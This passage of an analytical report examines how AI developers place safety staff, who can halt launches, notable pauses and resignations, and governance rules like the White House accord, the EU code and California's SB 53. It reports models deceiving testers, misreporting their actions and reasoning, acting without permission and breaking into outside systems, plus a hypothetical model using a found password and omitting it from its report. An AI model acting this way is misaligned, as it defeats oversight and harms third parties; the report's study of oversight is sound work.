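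On 28 September OpenAI announced it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont attributes the decision to security concerns that its researchers had raised. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that the model had been due in October. In tests of whether it followed people's intentions, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave false accounts of what it had done. It also continued tasks without asking permission and tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe, according to a summary in The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026).

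Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent, which is useful in an agent but a problem when it persists in something nobody authorised. Reports differ on whether OpenAI delayed this version or scrapped it.

Researchers raised this warning, but nothing more is known about who they were, and even less is known about who raised the one in August. Jain gave the reasons in public, which suggests that the safety team had a large part in the decision, but she may have been announcing a decision by Glaese, Chen or Altman. OpenAI has not disclosed who made it.

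OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update of 2025 despite its testers' unease. It is encouraging that this time, when the company found that a model was deceptive and unreliable, it blocked the launch, as it had promised after the GPT-4o failure. The researchers had a better case than the GPT-4o testers because they could name the behaviour and compare it with an earlier model's.

### Did moving safety staff into research help?

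Chen expected safety staff to influence decisions earlier if they worked inside research, and in the following months warnings led to changes in training runs, budgets and a launch. Critics expected the staff to lose influence or stop raising concerns. Neither happened in the cases that became public, which is some evidence against the critics. However, nobody outside OpenAI would know about any warnings the new arrangement suppressed, so the public cases are skewed in its favor.

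The August finding may be a success of the old arrangement rather than of the July reorganisation. OpenAI wrote the first version of its Critical threshold in 2023. The Preparedness team was presumably still under Heidecke and Scandinaro when it developed many of the tests that Astra underwent, since few companies could design, run and interpret a new set of cyber tests within days of a reorganisation. The monitoring gaps that OpenAI closed in August also date from before the July move, so they are not evidence against embedding safety staff in research.

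A written threshold better explains the measures of 7 August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required OpenAI to slow development of Astra until it had the right safeguards. Executives who ignored the finding would have broken a public promise. But someone still had to choose a cautious reading of the threshold, because OpenAI acted when it could not rule out a Critical rating, before it had confirmed one. Credit Suisse's managers, by contrast, responded to a breached limit by looking for a milder test.

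The threshold also cannot explain the two-week pause in training. OpenAI gives no dates for the pause, but its announcement of 18 August describes it as already finished. If so, the pause had begun by 4 August, three days before OpenAI announced the finding about Astra. It also covered the company's latest models in general. The Hugging Face incident is the more likely trigger. In its announcement, OpenAI lists the incident first of the two developments that added urgency and says work stopped immediately after it, although it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

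OpenAI had other reasons to be careful in August. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, reported that members of Congress were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill. The company was also preparing to sell shares, and another hacking incident would have been expensive. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* that more researchers would have left without a pause. If Freedman is right, safety staff had influence because they could resign and were hard to replace, which would be true whichever team they reported to.

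Anthropic is a rough comparison, since OpenAI's reorganisation could not have affected its staff. Some of Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to other systems during testing. In mid-August the company maintained that it did not need to pause if it followed its own safeguards, but by 2 September it had revealed a temporary pause in some of its advanced training, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Both companies paused after similar incidents and under similar pressure, which suggests that these mattered more than how OpenAI was organised, although Anthropic may also have paused partly because OpenAI already had.

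The pauses are weak evidence about where a company places its safety staff. Suppose, using invented numbers, that after a summer like this one, a company with embedded safety staff would pause 90 percent of the time and a company with separate safety staff 80 percent of the time. Someone who began with even odds on which arrangement a company had, and then saw it pause, should raise the probability that its staff were embedded from 50 percent to only 53 percent, or 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8). A pause in a quiet year, when most companies would have continued training, would be much better evidence.

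The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence for embedding safety staff in research. No published threshold seems to have forced it, because the framework's thresholds cover dangerous capabilities, while deception and overstepping permission are faults in behaviour. According to the reports, researchers raised their concern during testing, before any customer had used the model, which is what Chen said he wanted. By September the new reporting line had been in place for about two months.

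The September announcement came the week after OpenAI paused training and the day before AI executives were due at the White House. By then, Altman was publicly calling for the industry to slow down. A safety team whose chief executive already wants to slow down has an easier job, just as Hydro One's chief risk officer did. Altman's support could explain why the warnings succeeded, regardless of whom Jain reports to. A better test would be a case where Jain objected to a model that Chen and Altman both wanted to release, but no such case has become public.

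### Robinson's resignation

On 3 October, five days after OpenAI withheld the model, The Atlantic published David Robinson's essay on why he had resigned from the company. Robinson had led transparency work on the safety team, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), and had written the safety reports for 12 launches. He had been at OpenAI for three and a half years, so he had seen safety staff work both in separate teams and under research.

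Robinson argued that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", releasing a model, looking for problems and improving its safeguards. This guarantees occasional failures, and he thought they were growing as the models became more capable. He called his former colleagues hard-working and well-intentioned, but wrote that the company was rushing from launch to launch without enough care. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes passages from a TechCrunch report in which he blamed the culture. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) adds that he did not think new rules and laws would be enough.

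OpenAI had arguably just done what Robinson wanted by withholding a model before it caused harm. He might reply that OpenAI found the problem only after building the model, and that the agents that broke into other companies' systems were never on sale. Checks before a launch do not help with a model that can do damage during testing. His essay is one person's judgement, and an employee who resigns in protest is unlikely to dwell on what went well. But he spent years writing OpenAI's explanations of why each launch was safe enough, so he knew better than most how the company reached that conclusion.

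Bot Mutiny also mentions reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. TechCrunch reported no connection with Robinson's departure. The dismissals may have been justified, but they could make the remaining staff more cautious about what they write down.

Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power stations, where planning is slow and backup has several layers, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. OpenAI also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

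Several of these are the kind of layers Robinson had in mind. But layers of backup help most when they do not all fail for the same reason, and since July the people who build OpenAI's models, those who test them and those who judge the results have all ultimately reported to Chen. Among the measures in OpenAI's reply, only the outside testing is clearly done by people who do not report to Chen.

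## Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI: other arrangements and departures

OpenAI's competitors have organized their safety staff in different ways. Anthropic has an officer who approves decisions about risky models, and Google DeepMind has councils of executives. Microsoft and Meta broke up teams in 2023 and gave product groups more of the work. xAI has disclosed little about who does the work. It is easier to find out who has the authority to stop a model at these companies than whether anyone has tried, because no outside inquiry like Columbia's has examined any of them.

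### Who decides at Anthropic

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. The company manages catastrophic risks under a voluntary policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. According to the July 2026 version, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Its specialists assess the models and draft the report, and other staff look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve the report and decide how it affects training and release.

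The Responsible Scaling Officer resembles a bank's chief risk officer. The officer approves relevant decisions about developing and releasing models, reviews major contracts, checks that the safety work has enough resources and receives reports of breaches. If Amodei cannot go ahead without that approval, the officer can stop a model's development or release. But the policy does not specify what happens if the two disagree, or who the officer reports to.

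Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took on the role in 2024. Nobody could easily stop a warning from Kaplan reaching Amodei. But he also helps lead the research that produces the models, so he is partly judging his own work.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to be more detached. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. The company created the Trust to choose a growing share of its directors, and eventually a majority. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) gave the Trust the right to receive regular briefings, request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers.

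The board and the Trust normally learn of the decision after Amodei and the officer have made it. Both bodies must approve a risk report only if a major part of the case for going ahead is "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. Requiring approval here makes sense, because a company in a race will find that argument tempting. But the people who write and approve the report also decide how much to rely on the argument, and a report that simply finds the risk low doesn't need the Trust's approval.

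Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, either to the officer or to at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one board member must be able to receive it. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, and prompt notice of any that Anthropic confirms and that involve a material safety risk. The company promises not to retaliate, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns.

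This channel would have been useful at Nokia, where a software manager could report only to the executives he feared. But it covers breaches of the policy, so an employee who thinks a model is dangerous even though the company followed every procedure must persuade someone. At least 200 employees can read the complete risk report, which helps because many knowledgeable readers could notice if an executive slanted the findings. Until July, everyone with regular clearance could read it. Anthropic restricted access because the company was growing and some of the information was highly sensitive.

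### The pause Anthropic stopped promising

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in 2023, included a promise that could have stopped a project regardless of who was in charge. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic had committed to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The promise was softer than it sounds, because the May 2025 version of the policy allowed interim measures if the company could not immediately introduce the safeguards a model required.

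On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the promise, which had been the policy's firmest rule. It argued in the new introduction, which also appears in the April edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this had not happened yet. Kaplan, the executive responsible for the policy, defended the change to TIME, saying that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

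Anthropic still makes some conditional promises. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will at least match those measures. Both promises depend on knowing what competitors are doing, and Anthropic concedes that it often won't know enough.

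The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had written that it was increasingly hard to rule out that its models had crossed a policy threshold for automating AI research, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. There seems to be some truth both in the criticism that Anthropic dropped the rule just as it was about to become inconvenient and in the defense that a strict rule is a bad idea when nobody can measure whether it applies.

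The change probably weakened the position of junior safety staff, because a researcher who can no longer win an argument by pointing to a written promise has to persuade an executive instead. In April Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, but this leaves the decision to executives.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Executives used that discretion on 7 April 2026, six weeks after the rewrite, when Anthropic announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. The model was extremely good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave access to selected organisations, including several large technology companies, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers could exploit them.

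AI companies usually sell their best model as soon as they can, so the launch plan clearly differed from what it would otherwise have been. Anthropic said in the safety document published with the model that its policy had not required the restriction. The version in force at the time had thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. OpenAI's measures of 7 August, by contrast, followed a finding under a written cyber threshold.

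Anthropic has disclosed much less about how it reached the decision, which its policy assigned to Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company has not named the staff who argued for restricting the model, or said whether anyone argued against it or whether the Trust had any influence. It did disclose that, for the first time, it set aside 24 hours to review the model's behavior before staff began using an early version widely. By August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had a separate section on review before internal use.

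Restricting the model also hurt Anthropic less than cancelling it would have. The company could still work with large customers, and the announcement drew a lot of attention. A wave of break-ins traced to Claude would have been very bad for the company. So the case shows that Anthropic can hold back a model when no rule requires it to, but not that its safety staff could have forced that decision against the executives' wishes.

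### An outside reviewer and a six-week delay

The threshold for automated research has since become the most important one in the policy. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. If computing power and the efficiency of the methods each triple in a normal year, for example, the combined improvement is 9-fold (3 × 3). At double the pace, one year would bring two years' progress, or an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). Nobody can observe how fast progress would have been without AI's help, so staff have to estimate it.

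On 8 July 2026 Anthropic narrowed this threshold so that it would no longer be met if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. The company argued that such a trend might well continue instead of accelerating. This is reasonable, but the August risk report assessed models as of 15 July, only a week after the change. In May 2025 Anthropic had also excluded sophisticated insiders from one of its security standards, arguing that few employees could steal a model. Anthropic had a reason for each change, as Credit Suisse did each time it chose a milder test for Archegos.

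METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, checked the report's section on automated research, using a private version and other confidential data. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. It published the review on 5 November, 113 days after the date in question, so any decision about those models that depended on the review would have had to wait that long.

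On 10 November Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that the company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. An earlier filing had already warned that the company might "imminently" meet the threshold, so METR may only have confirmed what Anthropic was about to conclude, rather than changed its mind in five days.

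Under the rewritten policy, meeting the threshold does not by itself require a pause. But on 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned numbers that a thief could use to run a copy. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it also paused the general release of new advanced models.

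Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable models (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei would like the whole industry to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from teams that build and run its models, to alignment, security and monitoring. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Anthropic was thus turning researchers into safety staff, whereas OpenAI had put its existing safety staff under the head of research. The transferred staff will know the models well, which is the main advantage of an embedded unit. But some may hope to return to their old teams and so be reluctant to annoy them. Neither Nolan nor Lotz says whom the transferred staff now report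 to.

Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay, but Anthropic was under considerable outside pressure. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters when its shares began trading that month, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that it was not a safe AI company. Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The shares rose about 7 percent after the announcement, so investors did not seem to mind the delay.

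*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have much the same access as employees. They can see the work up close without depending on its leaders for promotion. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, encourages similar steps. It is too early to know whether the evaluators' objections change anything.

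### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind relies on committees more than on a single officer. Its Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research and products against the company's AI principles. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, who leads work on responsibility, have co-chaired it. Shane Legg, a co-founder and the chief AGI scientist, has led a separate AGI Safety Council, which focuses on extreme risks from very powerful systems.

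Under the company's Frontier Safety Framework, staff test whether a model is approaching a "critical capability level", at which it could cause severe harm without safeguards. If it is, they prepare a plan. The February 2025 version named three bodies that might approve the plan: the two DeepMind councils and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Once a model reaches a critical level, staff must also write a safety case, an argument that the safeguards reduce the risk enough. The appropriate body must accept it before general release. In September 2025 Google DeepMind extended these reviews to some large-scale internal uses of models.

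This gives the councils something like stop authority, and senior executives on them can act on what they hear. But Ibrahim and Legg also help run the organisation whose models they review. The framework does not specify which of the three bodies decides in a given case, how it votes, or whether DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, can overrule it. It also does not describe a direct route from DeepMind's safety researchers to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

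Google has not published a list of launches the councils delayed. As with OpenAI's board committee, outsiders can't tell whether the councils changed many models or approved everything.

### The teams Microsoft and Meta broke up

Microsoft's central Office of Responsible AI wrote the company's rules, and a separate ethics and society team worked closely with product designers and showed product staff how to apply them. The ethics team had about 30 people in 2020. Platformer reported that Microsoft moved most of them elsewhere in October 2022, leaving about seven, and closed the team in early 2023 during a round of 10,000 job cuts.

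John Montgomery, the vice president who announced the first change, told the team that Microsoft's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. He argued that responsible AI work was moving into the product teams, not disappearing. Microsoft kept the central office and later said it had increased the number of people doing this work, both there and in product teams.

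One of the ethics team's warnings is public. Before Microsoft began testing Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions, the team warned that the tool could imitate living artists and threaten their livelihoods, and proposed blocking the use of artists' names. Platformer reported that Microsoft began the test without adopting the team's proposals. Microsoft said it had changed the tool to address the concerns.

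In 2025 Microsoft published a Frontier Governance Framework for its most capable models. Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, decide whether to release a model after receiving a risk assessment and a recommendation. Staff can raise concerns anonymously, and the process is subject to internal audit and board oversight, as in the three lines model. Microsoft does not name the executives in the framework or describe any model they refused to release.

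Unlike Microsoft, Meta broke up its central Responsible AI team. In November 2023, The Information reported that most of the team was moving to Meta's generative AI product group, and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said it wanted them closer to the development of its core products, and that they would keep supporting responsible AI work across the company.

Business Insider had reported that the old team had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length with other groups before it could put its ideas into practice. Meta has not published anything showing whether the team's members gained or lost influence after they were embedded in the product groups.

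Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, senior decision-makers, whom the framework doesn't name, review the risk assessments. Meta promises not to release a model it judges to be high-risk, and to stop developing one it judges to be critical-risk, until it has reduced the risk.

Meta has been giving product teams more authority over ordinary product changes. NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of its reviews of privacy and safety risks. A team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new or complicated ones. But the product team would supply the answers that determined whether a change looked low-risk.

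### xAI

xAI, the Elon Musk company that makes the Grok chatbot and became part of SpaceX in February 2026, has disclosed the least. Its August 2025 Risk Management Framework described a plan to assign an "owner" to each major risk and steps the company might take in an emergency, including shutting a system down. The framework did not set out a reporting line from Grok's testers to a named executive, or give a safety committee the power to block a release.

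By early January 2026, three people with senior safety roles at xAI had announced that they were leaving. CNN named them as Vincent Stark, head of product safety; Norman Mu, who led safety work on the later stages of training; and Alex Chen, who led work on Grok's personality and behaviour. The news came as people were using Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children, and CNN's sources described Musk as hostile to restrictions on the model. None of the three publicly said they were leaving because warnings had been ignored.

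In February The Verge quoted a former employee who called safety "a dead org" at xAI. Musk told critics that safety was everyone's job, and that a separate department without power would only reassure outsiders. NASA's history supports his point about powerless departments. But if everyone is responsible for safety, there may be no one whose job is to insist on a delay. Critics of the three lines model raise the same problem about shared responsibility.

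In mid-January xAI restricted Grok's ability to edit images of real people, after regulators in several countries intervened. Nobody outside the company knows whether its safety staff had asked for this earlier. If they had, xAI did not act on their request until governments were also asking for it.

### What resignations can show

On 9 February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned with a public letter. He wrote that the world was in peril from AI, bioweapons and a series of connected crises. He said he had repeatedly seen, in himself and at Anthropic, how hard it was to let values govern actions, and that people at the company faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. He also hoped to study poetry. Anthropic thanked him and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety.

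Fifteen days later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Sharma did not mention that policy or name a warning that the company had refused, so his letter is much stronger evidence about the pressures he felt than about any particular decision, including this one.

Another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September. ABC7 San Francisco's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports his concern that companies were developing AI irresponsibly. He added that some of the people building it think it could endanger human lives before the end of the decade. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this time, important staff still at the company publicly agreed. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work. He replied that Coxon was right and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan, according to *An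 Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Hubinger's reply is more informative than the resignation, because in it a senior member of the safety staff said publicly that the company had not solved its central problem. His bosses could hardly have missed it, so a better reporting line would have added little.

Public interest surged in the days after Coxon's departure and grew as the heads of AI companies, including Amodei, called for a slowdown, according to *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). But Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that he had become convinced of the need for a slowdown over several months, partly because AI had been advancing so fast since about the summer. Anthropic had also revealed a temporary pause in some training a week before Coxon resigned.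 The resignation may have affected when Amodei spoke or how strongly, but it can't have caused the pause.

Most people with doubts do not resign. Mills (2026) reported in Axios on 24 November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be safely released. The article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources. The models were hard to contain or control in tests, and some hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared executives would put profit first.

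OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. It also said it had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security. This was probably the delay that Amodei announced six days later. If so, the Axios report did not cause the delay, and executives had acted on at least one serious worry while some of their staff thought they were out of touch.

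Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, but worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter, and nobody knows what share of the staff agree with them. Their doubts also don't show that warnings are ignored, since a company might accept every warning its safety staff gave and still employ many people who think the models are too dangerous.

Counting resignations has a similar problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 300 safety staff and loses 10 percent of them in an ordinary year. Thirty would leave even if executives had followed every recommendation, and newspapers would write about the two or three who published letters. Three departures from a small team like xAI's are more worrying than one from a large company, but readers still can't tell from them what the staff had asked for. Few resignations wouldn't be reassuring either, since people may stay for their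 shares, for their colleagues, or because they think their replacements would object less.

A resignation is better evidence when the person can describe a request, who received it and what happened next. Leike came closest, because he complained about computing power that OpenAI had publicly promised, and others could check whether his team received it. Sharma's and Coxon's broader complaints may be just as true but are much harder to check against a decision.

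## Rules that say whom safety staff must report to

Companies have mostly set their own reporting lines and changed them at will, but governments have begun to write rules about them. Six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, promising that a committee of directors would hear from the people who check their models. The European Union (EU) has a more detailed code of practice, and California has a law that gives some safety staff a protected way to reach directors. None of these gives safety staff stop authority.

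To compare these rules, suppose Dana leaves the pump maker Calder to test models at a frontier developer. Three weeks before a launch, she finds that in 3 of 200 test runs, the new model used a password someone had left in a file to log in to a computer outside the test, then left this out of its account of the task. The head of research thinks, perhaps correctly, that she set up the test badly.

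### The accord's four layers

The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the accord for their companies, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for OpenAI. SpaceX has since represented xAI, which it owns. The accord is two pages long, and one of those pages is for signatures, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

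The first layer is internal controls. Each company agreed to monitor what its models can do, and how well they follow human intentions, during training and use. The controls should cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should prevent models from breaking into other systems. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had already reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. Dana's test would be one of these internal controls.

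In the second layer, the company must "empower an internal team" to make sure the controls work and any problems get fixed, according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. The signatories did not specify who appoints this team, who pays it or whom it reports to day to day. The head of research at Dana's company could choose the team's members and set their bonuses without breaking the accord.

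The third layer is an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls work. The fourth is an independent board committee, which receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure problems get fixed.

The accord's fourth layer creates a reporting line to the board, but the wording leaves some doubt about who gets it. It mentions internal auditors, although the earlier layers require only an internal team. The accord is compatible with treating that team as either the internal auditor or an ordinary risk team. Under the standards of the Institute of Internal Auditors, the board would hire and fire the head of an internal audit team, while management would normally do so for a risk team.

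The accord also doesn't mention halting a launch. A committee that must see that problems are fixed could insist on a delay, but it could instead accept a promise to fix the model after release. OpenAI's board committee can halt a release, so it already has more explicit power than the accord requires.

Dana's finding should reach the committee in a report from her team. But the accord sets no schedule for these reports, and executives could presumably edit them first. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A board committee could have helped if those warnings had reached it directly, but it might have received only a reassuring summary if they had gone through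 the same executives.

### Deadlines for a voluntary promise

The accord originally had no dates. The six companies agreed on dates when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
| --- | --- |
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
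| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce how and when it will introduce technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent directors to check that it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

Oddly, companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have any minimum standards for the auditors to check. The audits themselves have no deadline, so the directors may meet in January without an outside report. The companies only "will aim" to hold that meeting, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026).

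The accord creates no legal duty, though President Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories accepted that Congress or regulators might turn it into law. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

Public deadlines can still put pressure on a company, because in January anyone can ask whether it has hired an auditor. Judging whether the auditor is any good is harder. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells this kind of assessment and would benefit from stricter rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could have the firm that designed its controls also assess them, or keep its biggest risks out of the audit.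 Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, similarly complains in Brookings' *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that companies can define the scope of their own oversight.

If Dana's company tells its auditor to examine only biological and chemical risks, the auditor will never see her three runs.

### The EU code's separate executive

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is also voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the binding AI Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act's rules on general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

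That chapter deals with systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. A company that signs it must define who is responsible for these risks at every level, from the board to the teams doing the work. The code then describes one arrangement that regulators will presume to be good enough:

- A board committee, or another suitable independent body, oversees how the company manages the risks.
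- Executives who run research or products are responsible for managing the risks their work creates.
- Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work and is responsible for risk assessments. This person must not also run research or product development.
- Someone such as a head of internal audit tells the board or independent body whether the whole process is adequate.

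The code's arrangement resembles the three lines model, and of these rules it comes closest to settling whether safety staff should sit inside research. It lets them work beside the researchers every day, but the executive responsible for assessing the risks can't also run the research.

By that standard, OpenAI's arrangement since July 2026 looks awkward, because Mia Glaese is vice president of both research and safety. Anthropic created a similar overlap when it made its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, its Responsible Scaling Officer. Neither company is necessarily breaking the code, because each may have given the monitoring job to someone else, and a company can meet the code's general requirement without using the model arrangement.

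The code also makes management responsible for giving these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. OpenAI's Superalignment team could have cited this when it asked for chips, although the code sets no amount. The code is less strict about independence. It lists enough independence for staff to assess risks without bias as one sign of a healthy risk culture, along with others such as incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking and anonymous surveys showing that staff feel comfortable raising concerns. A company can point to some of these signs without having all of them.

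Under the model arrangement, Dana's finding would go to an executive who isn't responsible for a launch. The head of research could dispute it, but he couldn't cut her bonus. The company could release the model only if it judged the risk acceptable by criteria it had written beforehand. But the code lets the company choose who makes that judgment, so the head of research might still get his way.

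### California's anonymous channel

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, exactly a year before the accord, and it took effect in January 2026. It gives safety staff a way to raise concerns without going through their managers, but it doesn't tell companies where to place those staff.

A developer that trains the most capable models and has annual revenue above $500 million must let certain employees report dangers anonymously inside the company. It must give an employee who reports a danger monthly updates on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused of wrongdoing in the report.

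The law protects employees who report to the state attorney general, to federal authorities, to their own managers or to colleagues with the authority to investigate. A company can't punish them for reporting or use a contract to silence them. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. This matters to someone like Dana, because a manager can nearly always give another reason for a disappointing bonus.

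However, the protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Dana qualifies, but a product designer who noticed the same behaviour might not. The danger must also be severe enough to count as a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, including cyberattacks by a model acting without meaningful human oversight. Dana may not be ready to claim that three stolen logins point to a risk of that size.

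Dana may have an easier argument if the company has broken its own rules. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Employees can report violations through the same channel. If the framework requires staff to investigate every unauthorised login before launch, she doesn't have to prove that anyone could die.

Even then, Dana's report might reach the directors too late. If they see reports only once every 91 days and she files hers at a random point between two of those dates, the chance that they see it within the three weeks before launch is 21 ÷ 91, or about 23 percent. Officers can act sooner, and a sensible company wouldn't hold an urgent report for the quarterly pack, but the law would allow the delay.

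### Laws that go further in other fields

The EU's whistleblower directive is the closest European equivalent of California's channel. Employers with at least 50 workers must provide an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The directive has covered suspected breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Unlike SB 53, it doesn't limit protection to safety staff. The channel is of little use to Dana if she works in San Francisco and thinks the launch is dangerous but legal.

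Regulators have set much stricter reporting rules for other kinds of risk staff. Federal Reserve rules require the chief risk officer of a large American bank holding company to report directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The officer's pay must be consistent with objectively assessing the bank's risks. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms, including some owned by Google and Meta, to have a compliance function independent of their operations. The head of that function reports directly to the company's management body and can't be removed without its approval.

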